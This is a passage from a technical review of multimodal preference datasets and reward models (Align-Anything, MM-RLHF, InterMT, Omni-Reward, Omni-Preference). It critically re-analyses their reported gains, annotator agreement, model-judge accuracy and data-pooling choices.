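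Even the better row implies noisy labels. If the training pairs resemble the held-out ones, the answer labeled as preferred fails to win in 33% to 43% of them, though some of those may be ties. Without feedback, a human rater's implied error rate on TI2T was about 25%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the synthetic labels don't look cleaner than human ones.

Training on the synthetic pairs nevertheless worked better. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the benchmark score, with the same number of pairs.

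| Benchmark and initial model | Initial score | DPO | DPO with LLF | PPO | PPO with LLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B (TI2T) | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B (TI2T) | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B (TI2T) | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B (TI2T) | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
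| ImageReward, Chameleon-7B (T2I) | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| HPS v2, Chameleon-7B (T2I) | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| InterleavedBench, Chameleon-7B (TI2TI) | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Video-ChatGPT, Qwen2-VL-7B (TV2T) | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| AIR-Bench, Qwen2-Audio-7B (TA2T) | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

LLF beat the plain labels in all 18 comparisons. Some margins are very small, and Ji and colleagues report no repeated runs, but such a consistent result is still meaningful evidence that LLF helps.

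The reason for LLF's advantage is less clear. In LLF, both responses come from the model about to be trained, which suits DPO best. Most of the plain pairs compare outputs of other models, so part of the advantage may come from using the model's own answers, regardless of what the feedback contains. A fair control would sample two answers from the initial model, collect a plain preference between them, and train on that.

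TI2TI comes closest to this control, because Chameleon-7B also generated both responses in the original pairs. LLF still scored higher, by 0.05 points with DPO and 0.43 with PPO, on a benchmark where the initial model scored 1.63. This suggests that the feedback itself helps, at least on this task.

Ji and colleagues also think LLF works better on stronger models, because the 13B version of LLaVA gained more than the 7B version. The 13B model did gain more in three of the four comparisons. But LLF's advantage over plain labels is larger for the 13B model in two comparisons and for the 7B model in the other two, so the evidence is weak.

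Ji and colleagues also trained feedback models on smaller amounts of language feedback, equal to 25%, 50% and 75% of the plain preference data, and generated the same number of pairs with each model. DPO on these pairs still beat DPO on the plain labels, and using less feedback didn't weaken the results much. Less feedback can be enough because a trained feedback model can comment on as many answers as developers like. Ji and colleagues conclude that a small amount of written feedback is a better investment than many plain labels. At 25%, that holds only if an item of feedback costs less than four times as much as a plain choice, but writing a critique and a refinement takes much longer than picking a winner.

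### The "5.83 times" figure

Align-Anything reports that LLF brings an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary preference training. This figure appears to be an average of ratios, in which the gain with LLF is divided by the gain without it. If one of the gains without LLF is close to zero, its ratio can be extreme enough to dominate the average.

On Video-ChatGPT, plain DPO raised the score from 3.01 to 3.03 and DPO with LLF raised it to 3.29, a gain 14 times as large. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the true ratio could be between about 9 and 28. On MIA-Bench, the 13B model gained 5.09 points with LLF and 0.38 without it, a ratio of 13.4. In three of the 18 comparisons, plain training lowered the score, so the ratio is negative and can't be read as a multiple.

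The remaining 15 ratios have a mean of 3.7 and a median of 2.0, and the two largest make up half of the total. Ji and colleagues don't publish their calculation, and simple averages of the table don't give 5.83. All 18 ratios average 2.8, and the DPO ratios average 5.0 without their one negative case.

The median is a better guide, and it suggests that LLF roughly doubled the gain in a typical comparison, though a doubled gain can still be small. On HPS v2, DPO with LLF improved the score by 1.7%, compared with 1.5% for plain DPO.

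### Human critiques in MM-RLHF

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), released a few months later, tests more directly whether critiques help a model learn from human labels. Its dataset contains about 120,000 preference pairs from roughly 30,000 questions. Most of the questions concern images and 4,235 concern video, so the dataset covers TI2T and TV2T. The responses to the image questions come from Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-OV-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

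More than 50 annotators worked on the Align-Anything dataset for two months, while eight experts checked samples and sent poor ones back. For every response, an annotator scores helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image or video, and briefly notes the reason for each score. The annotator then ranks all the responses and explains the ranking. If the responses are all equally poor, the annotator writes a correct answer. If they are equally good, the annotator adds deliberate errors to create a losing version.

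People wrote these reasons because Zhang and colleagues distrust AI judges on close comparisons. In one of their examples, a geometry question doesn't give enough information to calculate the length of a side. AI judges tend to reward a response that gives an answer anyway, but the human annotator noticed that the question had no solution. In another example, the answer options conflict with the question, and the AI judge ranked the responses and gave a plausible-sounding rationale. These cases make the worry about shared critiques more concrete, because a rater could well accept a fluent defence of the wrong answer.

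The human notes are accurate but short, and models learned little from them directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand each note into a fuller critique. They instructed it to keep the strengths and weaknesses in the note, make the text more professional and rigorous, and avoid speculation. Making a short note comprehensive without adding anything is hard, and the group doesn't report how often GPT-4o added unsupported claims.

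They then trained a 7B reward model with two parts. One part writes a critique of a response, and the other outputs a score based on the question, the response and the critique. The scoring part uses the annotated critique during training and the model's own critique in normal use. The test set has 170 pairs.

| Version of the reward model | Pairs correct | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
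| Trained on preferences only | 75% | 50% |
| Also trained on the short human notes | 79% | 57% |
| Also trained on the expanded critiques | 85% | 67% |
| Same as above, but given the human critique during the test | 93% | 87% |

The rise from 75% to 79% is about seven pairs, which could easily be chance. The rise to 85% is about 17 pairs and more convincing, although the pairs aren't independent because several come from each question. With expanded critiques, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% on long answers and from 70% to 92% on video, but fell from 79% to 71% on short answers and fell slightly on safety questions. Critiques may help most when two answers differ in many ways, but these categories are too small to be sure.

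The same person ranked the responses and wrote the critiques, so the critiques often reveal which response that person preferred. A model can therefore match the label by recognising which critique is more favourable, without checking the image. Raters who read someone else's critiques can do the same, so the 93% result needs a different reading from that of Zhang and colleagues, who take it as a sign of how much critique quality matters.

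Bad critiques can also lower the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy fell when the model wrote several critiques per response and averaged the resulting scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to occasional inaccurate critiques.

They had a 7B model generate eight answers per question, ranked the answers with reward models, and trained on the resulting pairs. This worked far worse than training on human-ranked answers from other models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were sometimes wrong. Using a model's own answers therefore doesn't guarantee good pairs, which makes it more likely that the feedback is part of why LLF works.

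Researchers could test whether critiques improve human labels by using pairs like those in MM-RLHF, where an annotator deliberately added errors to one answer, so the correct choice is known. They could show raters these pairs with and without critiques, and count correct choices instead of agreement. For audio, they could make the damaged version by cutting half a second from a recording or removing one of the requested sounds. By including some critiques that praise the damaged version, they could also measure how often raters follow the text over what they hear.

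## InterMT: preferences over multi-turn conversations in text and images

Comparing answers that mix text and pictures requires models that can produce them. These were so scarce in 2024 that Align-Anything-200K used one model, Chameleon-7B, for all its TI2TI pairs. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) worked around this shortage by having a model that reads text and images write each answer as text and mark where pictures should go. Separate tools then supply the pictures.

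A group that includes several members of the Align-Anything team released InterMT in May 2025. InterMT covers whole conversations rather than single answers, since people often ask for changes after seeing a picture. The dataset has 15,604 opening questions, about 52,600 conversations with an average of 5.33 images each, and 32,459 human annotations.

### Questions that lead to conversations

Chen and colleagues started with 100,000 image-text examples. Of these, 72.1% came from public datasets, 22.8% came from websites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and 5.1% were written by people for the project. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each prompt was likely to lead to further questions and to help with filtering and rewriting. About one in six examples became a "seed question", the opening message of a conversation.

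GPT-4o's instructions listed reasons why a conversation might continue, such as a request that is vague, open-ended or needs several steps. A request for help redesigning a living room is more likely to lead to follow-up messages than a question about when a painting was made. InterMT is therefore a better source of data for design work, tutorials and illustrated stories than for quick questions about a picture.

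The public sources include Align-Anything-200K, MM-RLHF, and older datasets that Align-Anything-200K had already reused, such as RLHF-V and LLaVA-Instruct-150K, so combining these collections makes duplicate requests even more likely.

### How a text model produces a picture

Eight models write the messages: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, Qwen2-VL-72B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma 3-27B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They work as agents, meaning they can use tools. Wherever a picture would help, the agent inserts a placeholder tag containing the word "Image" and a short caption. GPT-4o reads the caption and its context, then chooses one of three kinds of tool.

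Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a worn wooden chair and asks how to restore it. An answer might contain these placeholders:

| Caption in the placeholder | Tool | Picture in the finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| "sanding a chair leg along the grain" | web image search | a photograph from Google Images or Pinterest |
| "the user's chair painted dark green" | image editing with Gemini 2.0 Flash | an altered copy of the user's photograph |
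| "cutaway view of a glued joint" | image generation with FLUX.1-schnell or Stable Diffusion | a new illustration |

The tools can return several candidates for one placeholder. Chen and colleagues pick the candidate with the highest score S, where

$$S = 0.7 \times \text{visual quality} + 0.3 \times \text{match with the caption}$$

The visual quality score combines resolution, sharpness, contrast and colourfulness, with a penalty for very dark or very bright pictures. The image-text match score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image.

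In practice the caption probably counts for much less than 30%. The formula rescales each quality measure so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but it only converts CLIP similarity from a scale of −1 to 1 into a scale of 0 to 1. Typical CLIP similarities run from about 0.15 to 0.35, so the caption match can change S by roughly 0.03. Sharpness has a weight of 0.25 within visual quality, so it can change S by 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. A sharp picture of the wrong chair could easily beat a slightly softer picture of the right one. Later filters, in which models such as GPT-4o check consistency across turns, may catch some of these mistakes.

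### From one question to thousands of conversations

The agents also play the user, proposing ten follow-up messages after each answer. They are told to act as a curious and thoughtful person, and can react emotionally, dig deeper, challenge the answer, ask for the next step or end the conversation. Chen and colleagues drop malformed and repetitive messages, usually keeping one to three. For each of these, they sample at least ten answers and usually keep two to four.

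Every answer they keep can lead to new questions, so the conversations form a tree. If M is the number of questions kept at a turn and N is the number of answers kept per question, the number of paths through the tree after n turns is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} M_i \times N_i$$

With two questions and three answers at every turn, the number of paths grows sixfold each time:

| Turns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
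|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1,296 | 7,776 |

The first turn has only one question, the seed, which halves the last figure to 3,888. Even so, a full tree would need more than 15,000 candidate answers per seed and produce too many conversations for people to judge. Chen and colleagues therefore prune paths with irrelevant images or follow-ups that stray too far, then select from the rest for image quality, coherence and variety. This leaves 52,600 conversations, about 3.4 per seed, and 42% of them have at least five turns.

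The tree is also useful for training. Two answers that branch from the same question share the same history, so a preference between them depends only on the latest turn. A preference between two whole conversations is harder to interpret, because they share the seed but can contain different follow-up questions, and one might win because its simulated user asked for something easier.

The simulated users are a weakness of the dataset. People judged the answers, but a model wrote the follow-up questions. A real user who dislikes a picture may write "no, the other one" or give up, while a model prompted to be thoughtful will probably write a clear and complete request. The labels therefore give little evidence about how well an assistant handles unclear complaints.

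### What annotators do

Annotators compare two conversations. They first score each turn from 0 to 3 on four criteria and choose the better turn in each pair. They then score each whole conversation on five more criteria and choose the better one.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Single turn | match between text and image; visual quality; coherence with earlier turns; text quality |
| Whole conversation | awareness of context; helpfulness and completeness; recognition of crucial steps; match between text and images; consistent style |

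For two conversations of five turns each, this means 50 scores, five choices between turns and one choice between conversations. Annotators also write language feedback and give reasons for their scores. A separate quality-control team reviews the work and sends back annotations with low consistency. The researchers then check a sample. Chen and colleagues put this sample at 20% of the data in their account of the annotation process, but in the later conference version they give 5–10% for random checks by experts and the researchers.

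Annotators base their final preference on their combined scores, so some of the scoring rules could affect it. For instance, a conversation with an image in only one turn automatically gets 3 for consistent style, while one with four good but slightly mismatched pictures might get 2. A model trained on these labels could learn to include fewer pictures, although a conversation that lacks a picture the user needed loses points on other criteria.

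Agreement between annotators ranges from 81% to 86% across the nine criteria without language feedback, well above the 63% that Ji and colleagues reported for TI2TI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because InterMT measured agreement on separate criteria and Ji and colleagues measured it on overall preferences. InterMT's annotators could also withdraw items such as pairs of nearly identical answers, highly subjective tasks and questions beyond their knowledge, which removes many of the cases where careful people would disagree.

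Chen and colleagues write that language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gains in their published figures are smaller. Agreement rose by 4.6 points for crucial steps, 4.4 for the match between text and image within a turn, and 1.7 for visual quality, the three criteria for which they give results with feedback. As with Align-Anything, agreement could also have risen because the same written feedback influenced the annotators.

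The nine scores may overlap in what they measure. Scores for how well text and image match have a correlation of up to 0.81 with scores for visual quality. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people need to perceive each modality clearly before they can judge how the two fit together. A simpler explanation is that an attractive picture makes annotators more generous on both criteria.

### Model judges on the same conversations

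Human annotation on this scale is expensive, so Chen and colleagues tested whether models could do the scoring. They report about 60% agreement with people on single turns and markedly lower agreement on whole conversations, and they advise against replacing human annotators until model feedback proves reliable. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The table gives the range of their average results, with and without an instruction to explain each judgment.

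| Comparison with human judgments | Single turns | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same score from 0 to 3 | 61–67% | 51–57% |
| Correlation between scores | 0.18–0.24 | 0.09–0.19 |
| Picks the same response from a pair | 50–54% | 51–55% |

The advice looks sound, but the evidence that whole conversations are harder to judge is weaker than it first appears. Most of the drop in score agreement comes from one criterion, how well text and images match across the conversation. On that criterion, models gave the same score as people only 5% to 30% of the time. Without it, average agreement on whole conversations is about 64%, the same as on single turns. Random scoring on a four-point scale would match 25% of the time, so 5% suggests that people and models used the scale differently. The average correlation does fall, from 0.21 on single turns to 0.15 on whole conversations, but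 both figures are low.

The choices between pairs are more worrying, because guessing would give 50%. A judge can match many human scores by always giving the most common score. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the models were partly guessing, and found that some consistently favoured responses in a particular position. Asking the models for an explanation made little difference.

Judges did much better when they described which steps of a conversation were crucial and whether the user's task was complete. The best score was 4.38 out of 5. GPT-4o rated each description against a human reference, and three experts reviewed its ratings. A model might therefore help annotators keep track of a long conversation even if it shouldn't choose the winner.

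These results are from early 2025, and newer judges are better. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that frontier models reached 76–79% on mixed text-and-image answers to prompts from one benchmark, ISG-Bench. It also reports that, for the leading judges, results on its other prompt sources were within 5 to 8 points of one another. The test uses pairs on which human experts largely agree, so the same models may not reach 76% on InterMT, but newer judges are worth testing on InterMT before ruling out model labels for similar data.

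The human labels contain a pattern that a model can learn. A judge that Chen and colleagues trained on them matched human preferences 75% of the time. They built their judges on open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial models that barely beat chance. The training and test sets shared no seed questions, but the same eight agents produced the responses in both, using the same tools. Part of the 75% could therefore come from the judge recognising answers by particular agents, such as GPT-4o or LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the oldest and smallest of the eight.

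Labels for single turns were also more useful for training than labels for whole conversations, perhaps because differences between follow-up questions add noise to the conversation labels.

### Assembled answers and generated ones

The main objection to InterMT is that its responses come from a text model with tools, which may make different mistakes from a model that generates text and images itself. A reward model trained on one kind of mistake may miss the other.

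A typical fault of assembled answers is that the text doesn't match the picture. The agent writes the text first, so it may refer to "the brass handle on the left" when the tool returned a drawer with no handle. An image generator that receives only a caption has no record of the conversation, so it can easily give a story's main character a new face in each turn. A model that generates both text and images can use its earlier pictures as context, which should help with continuity, but its pictures may be less sharp or have more garbled lettering than a specialised generator's. Retrieved photographs have no generation errors, so their main problem is poor relevance.

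Agents also have to decide when to use a tool. *ATP-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models on planning tool calls for illustrated answers and found that they struggled to plan coherently, especially for travel and renovation. The models also differed in how often they called tools and which ones they tended to use. An InterMT label can therefore reflect the agent's plan, the wording of its caption, GPT-4o's choice of tool or the picture itself. The preference alone doesn't show which of these caused the problem, though a written critique might.

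The objection matters little to developers of tool-using assistants, since their systems make the same kinds of mistakes. Such assistants may also be more than a temporary solution. *LLM-I* (2025) presents an agent that can search for images, generate them, edit them or draw them with code, and reports that the agent beat earlier methods by a large margin on four benchmarks. The paper argues that a unified model has only one of these tools, because it generates everything itself. For example, an answer about last week's election needs a real photograph, and an accurate chart is easier to draw with code.

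InterMT's labels for whether an answer needs a picture and whether its steps are in the right order should transfer to a unified model better than its labels for visual quality and continuity, which depend much more on the image generator. DPO would also need the extra training step that Rafailov and colleagues use when responses come from other models. As with Align-Anything-200K, it may be safest to keep the prompts and criteria and collect new answers and judgments.

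The placeholder method could also work for audio and video. The agents' instructions already include example tags for both, such as one for the sound of rain, but Chen and colleagues used only text and images and left the other modalities to future work. The tools would then need to keep a voice or a moving character consistent over several turns.

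## Omni-Reward: user-written criteria for nine tasks, and a training set pooled from existing data

Align-Anything-200K and InterMT apply the same list of criteria to every response of a given kind. When one user wants a technical answer and another wants a simple one, a single label will be wrong for one of them. Omni-Reward (Jin et al.) attaches a plain-language criterion to a comparison, and the label applies only to that criterion.

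Omni-Reward appeared in October 2025 and was published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its two datasets have little in common. Omni-RewardBench is a test set of 3,725 human-labeled records covering nine tasks. Omni-RewardData is a training set covering four tasks, with about 317,000 pairs, mostly copied from earlier collections.

### Opposite labels for the same pair

Each record in Omni-RewardBench has the form (x, y₁, y₂, c, p): a prompt, two responses, a criterion and a label. In one of the published examples, the prompt is a piece of classical music with a request to describe it. Response y₁ gives the time signature, names the instruments and follows the music to its climax. Response y₂ calls it a sad piece that becomes intense and then calms down. The pair produces two records:

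| Criterion c | Label p |
|---|---|
| uses technical musical vocabulary | y₁ |
| is easy for a general audience to understand | y₂ |

Without the criterion, these records would cancel out in training. Let d be the difference between the two scores, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The Bradley-Terry penalty for both records together is

$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest at d = 0. The reward model would learn that the two answers are equally good, which is wrong for both users. Jin and colleagues make the criterion part of the input, so the score becomes r(c, x, y). The two records then involve two separate differences, one of which can be positive and the other negative.

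A written critique also conveys more than a bare choice, but it explains a judgment, while a criterion defines what the judgment is about.

The "users" here are three doctoral students in computer science, all of them authors of the paper. Their guidelines told them to examine both responses before writing criteria on which the two could be compared. Real users usually say what they want before they see any output. Criteria written afterwards are more likely to separate the two responses, which may be why only 441 of the 3,725 labels (12%) are ties. (The paper doesn't give this count, but its accuracy percentages imply it.)

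### Where the test pairs come from

The table follows the paper's appendix. The main text gives different model counts for three tasks: 13 for T2T, 14 for TI2T and 4 for TA2T.

| Task | Records | Prompt sources | Response pool | Criteria per pair | Distinct pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 417 | RMB, RPR | 15 models, from Vicuna-7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | 154 |
| TI2T | 528 | MIA-Bench, VLFeedback | 19 models, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.8 | 189 |
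| TV2T | 443 | VCGBench-Diverse | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-VL-Max, Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.6 | 170 |
| TA2T | 357 | OpenAQA | Qwen-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 128 |
| T2I | 509 | HPDv2, Rapidata | 27 models, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2 | 7.6 | 67 |
| T2V | 529 | GenAI-Bench | 8 models, including OpenSora and AnimateDiff | 4.4 | 120 |
| T2A | 411 | Audio-Alpaca | Tango | 3.0 | 137 |
| T23D (text to 3D object) | 302 | 3DRewardDB | MVDream | 4.2 | 72 |
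| TI2I (image editing) | 229 | GenAI-Bench | 10 models, including InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2 | 2.0 | 115 |

The last column is the number of records divided by the average number of criteria per pair. This calculation assumes that each of the 3,725 "preference pairs" is one pair under one criterion, as the record format suggests. If so, the benchmark has only about 1,150 distinct pairs of responses.

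This matters most for T2I, where all 509 records come from about 67 pairs of images. A judge that misreads one image can get seven or eight labels wrong. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be about ±4 points if all the untied T2I labels were independent, and about ±11 points if only the image pairs were independent. The true margin is somewhere in between, so small differences between models on this task are weak evidence that one is better.

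### What the filters removed

Jin and colleagues dropped 23% of records for vague or overly specific criteria and 15% for conflicting labels, and they add these to get 38%. Both percentages therefore refer to the original set, which must have held about 6,000 records. Of the roughly 4,600 records with a usable criterion, about one in five had conflicting labels.

The test for consensus was probably strict enough that the annotators dropped many records with a two-to-one majority, as well as three-way splits (one vote for each response and one for a tie). About one in five records was dropped, and random voting would produce three-way splits 22% of the time. The annotators agreed far more than they would have by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their three-way splits should have been much rarer than the dropped records.

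Removing records that annotators disagreed on makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, so a judge that contradicts one is more likely to be wrong. It also makes the test easier than real use. If a judge got 75% of the remaining records right and matched a randomly chosen annotator on half of the contested ones, its accuracy on all records with a usable criterion would be about 70%.

The filter may also have changed which preferences the benchmark covers. Two of the published criteria are that a sword's handle should be clearly green and brown, and that a dog should look cute and playful. People will disagree more about the dog, so if the filter removed criteria like that one more often, the benchmark lost some of the personal variation it was meant to capture. Jin and colleagues don't report removals by task, so it is hard to tell whether this happened. They argue that explicit criteria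 leave little room for cultural or individual differences, which makes the small, similar group of annotators less of a problem. This argument is convincing for the sword's colors but much less so for whether a dog looks cute and playful.

At least one label that passed the filter looks doubtful. The question in this TA2T record is what time of day a clip was recorded, and the criterion is a detailed description of the audio. The answer labelled as better is short, mentions trains and describes no sounds. The other lists sounds typical of morning, daytime and evening without saying which ones are in the clip. An audio version of GPT-4 chose this longer answer, which counts as an error, though neither answer is clearly better by the criterion.

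A test set can also keep contested pairs and warn readers about them, as *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does for generated music. Its annotators gave a confidence score from 1 to 5 with every choice, and three annotators then relabelled all 500 test pairs. The new labels matched the old ones about 75% of the time, which helps readers decide how much weight to give a judge's score on that test.

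### How judges scored in early 2025

The newest models in the published results date from early 2025. The table gives the percentage of labels each judge matched, excluding ties, so guessing would give 50%. The average covers 35 existing models, or six for the audio tasks. The last column gives the results for a reward model that Jin and colleagues trained on Omni-RewardData.

| Task | Average | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
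|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 78 | 87 | 88 | 85 | 86 |
| TI2T | 69 | 76 | 76 | 68 | 73 |
| TV2T | 74 | 77 | 79 | 75 | 79 |
| TA2T | 66 | 71 | – | 68 | 75 |
| T2I | 65 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 67 |
| T2V | 67 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 73 |
| T2A | 53 | 53 | – | 61 | 66 |
| T23D | 64 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| TI2I | 58 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 66 |

Jin and colleagues identify generated sound, 3D objects and image editing as weak areas for existing models. On 3D objects and image editing, it was mostly the smaller models that struggled, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on these tasks than on ordinary image generation. On sound, by contrast, the six existing models that could take audio averaged barely better than a coin flip.

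When the judges could also answer "tie", their T2A scores fell sharply. Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers dropped from 241 to 131, although only 15 of the 411 labels are ties. It presumably answered "tie" for many pairs where people could hear a difference.

Omni-Reward averages each model's scores over the tasks it supports, so its overall ranking can compare models on different tasks. With ties included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first among commercial models at 66.5%, ahead of GPT-4o at 64.6%, but Claude's average excludes the two audio tasks. On the other seven tasks, GPT-4o averages 67.8%, which is higher than Claude's 66.5%.

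Judge models were also less accurate when a criterion conflicted with their default preference. Jin and colleagues first asked models which response they preferred with no criterion, then compared accuracy on records where the criterion agreed with that preference and records where it didn't. Accuracy was 26% lower on the conflicting records for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a model labels data under varied criteria, its errors are therefore likely to favour the responses it prefers by default.

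Newer scores reported for Omni-RewardBench can come from an unrelated test with the same name. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,375 comparisons of text answers to questions that combine text, sound and an image or video. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on it, but this doesn't show progress on the earlier benchmark. The newer test has no written criteria, and its pairs are easier because an automatic ranking first picks the best and worst of several answers.

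Other groups have since used criteria written for individual prompts. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that such criteria consistently improved Qwen3-VL judges on questions about images, bringing a 30-billion-parameter model close to GPT-5.4. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) uses 7,165 criteria, such as whether a voice pronounces "crochet" correctly. A judge can check these criteria on one output at a time, so they work for any number of responses, but they miss faults that involve several outputs, such as sound that doesn't match the video.

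Scoring each response separately worked badly with Omni-Reward's looser criteria. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 53.3% this way and 71.6% when it compared two responses directly.

### A training set from ten sources

Writing criteria by hand for hundreds of thousands of pairs would be very expensive, so Omni-RewardData relies on existing datasets and models. Its 248,000 general pairs keep their original labels and have no criterion. The other 69,000 or so (marked "new criteria" below) are pairs from existing datasets with a criterion added to each.

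| Task | Subset | Pairs | Task total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI2T | RLAIF-V | 83,124 | |
| | OmniAlign-V-DPO | 50,000 | |
| | RLAIF-V, new criteria | 15,867 | |
| | VLFeedback, new criteria | 12,311 | 161,302 |
| T2T | Skywork-Reward-Preference | 50,000 | |
| | Skywork-Reward-Preference, new criteria | 16,376 | |
| | UltraFeedback, new criteria | 7,901 | 74,277 |
| T2I | HPDv2 | 50,000 | |
| | EvalMuse | 2,944 | |
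| | HPDv2, new criteria | 8,959 | |
| | Open-Image-Preferences, new criteria | 8,105 | 70,008 |
| T2V | VideoDPO | 10,000 | |
| | VisionReward | 1,795 | 11,795 |
| **All** | | | **317,382** |

Half of the pairs involve questions about images, fewer than 4% involve video, and none involve audio. No video pair has a written criterion. Up to about 41,000 pairs could appear twice, because three of the sources supply both general pairs and pairs with new criteria.

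For each record with a criterion, GPT-4o reads a prompt and two responses, writes a criterion that favours one of them, and adds the matching label. It can favour the response that lost in the original dataset. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B then check whether the label fits the criterion. Jin and colleagues use several checkers to reduce the bias of relying on GPT-4o alone, and argue that checking a label is easier than writing a criterion.

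That seems reasonable, but its side effect is similar to the human filter's. If the three smaller models reject a subtle but valid criterion, the training set loses a hard example. The paper doesn't report the rejection rate or how many checkers had to agree.

### What pooling gains and loses

Pairs are easy to pool because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. A dataset with five-point ratings and one with simple choices can be combined without aligning their scales once both are converted to pairs.

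Jin and colleagues tested the benefit by training the same model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on different parts of the pool. The table shows accuracy on Omni-RewardBench, without ties.

| Training data | T2T | TI2T | T2I | T2V | T2A | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 66 | 59 | 61 | 55 | 62 |
| T2T only | 85 | 67 | 51 | 50 | 58 | 64 |
| TI2T only | 86 | 74 | 48 | 55 | 64 | 66 |
| T2I and T2V only | 60 | 55 | 68 | 74 | 59 | 65 |
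| Everything | 86 | 73 | 67 | 73 | 66 | 74 |
| Everything except the criteria records | 62 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 66 | 66 |

Training only on generated images and video lowered accuracy at judging text from 74% to 60%. Training on the full pool avoided this drop and stayed within about a percentage point of specialised training on each task. The full pool's main advantage therefore seems to be that it covers more tasks, since the extra pairs added little on tasks that already had data.

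Training without the criteria records lowered T2T accuracy to 62%, below the untrained model, probably because the model learned a single standard for good answers and stopped using the criterion. Leaving the records out made no difference for images, even though 17,000 of them concern images. One possible reason is that most image criteria favour the picture that looks better overall. HPSv2, a scorer built to predict general preferences between images, had the highest T2I accuracy of any model, at 74%. However, some of the test images come from HPDv2, the dataset HPSv2 was trained on, which may have raised its accuracy.

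Accuracy on text-to-audio (T2A) rose from 55% to 66%, which is surprising because the training set contained no audio pairs. However, the trained model's lead over other judges is smaller than it appears in the main results. With ties included, it scores 64% and the next best judge scores 45%, but Jin and colleagues chose its threshold for calling a tie to maximize accuracy on the test. Without ties, it beats Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 22 labels out of 396.

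Still, the gain over the untrained model suggests that training on text and image pairs can improve how well a model matches output to a request, even when the output is sound. But those pairs contain no examples of badly generated sound, so the gain is a weak argument against collecting audio preferences.

The main drawback of pooling datasets is that "better" no longer has a consistent meaning, even within one task. For generated images, HPDv2 records which picture people liked, while EvalMuse mainly records whether the picture matches its prompt. The general pairs include no criterion showing which meaning applies, so the largest source can dominate. RLAIF-V, which favors faithfulness to the image, supplies 61% of the TI2T pairs, counting those with new criteria. On VL-RewardBench, a separate test of judgments about images, the trained model scored 89% on detecting invented details, the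 highest of the models listed, but only 51% on general questions, where another model reached 85%. A developer could reduce the imbalance by sampling sources more evenly, or by writing a short criterion for each source that states what its labels favor.

Pooling also makes it harder to keep training and test data separate. Omni-RewardData and Omni-RewardBench both draw on HPDv2 and VLFeedback, and Jin and colleagues don't describe any check for prompts that appear in both.

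Jin and colleagues release their data, benchmark and models under CC BY-NC 4.0, the same non-commercial licence as Align-Anything-200K. They don't list the licences of the ten source datasets, and a new licence on the pool can't remove conditions that the original owners set. A company would have to check each source, and may find it simpler to rebuild the pool from the sources it may use.

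## Omni-Preference: labels and reasons produced without human annotators

Omni-RewardData has no audio and little video. Omni-Preference has about 24,000 pairs that involve audio or video, none of them labelled by people. In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write the answers, choose the better one in each pair and explain the choice, then trained a reward model of the same name on the resulting data.

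The dataset covers questions about images, video and audio (TI2T, TV2T and TA2T), but all the answers are text, so it has no examples of good or bad generated images, video or audio.

### A stronger and a weaker model answer the same question

For each question, Kong and colleagues take one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, so the two are likely to differ in quality. Answers can be up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). The pipeline samples 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. In a video of three and a half minutes, that is one frame every six or seven seconds, which could easily miss a quick gesture.

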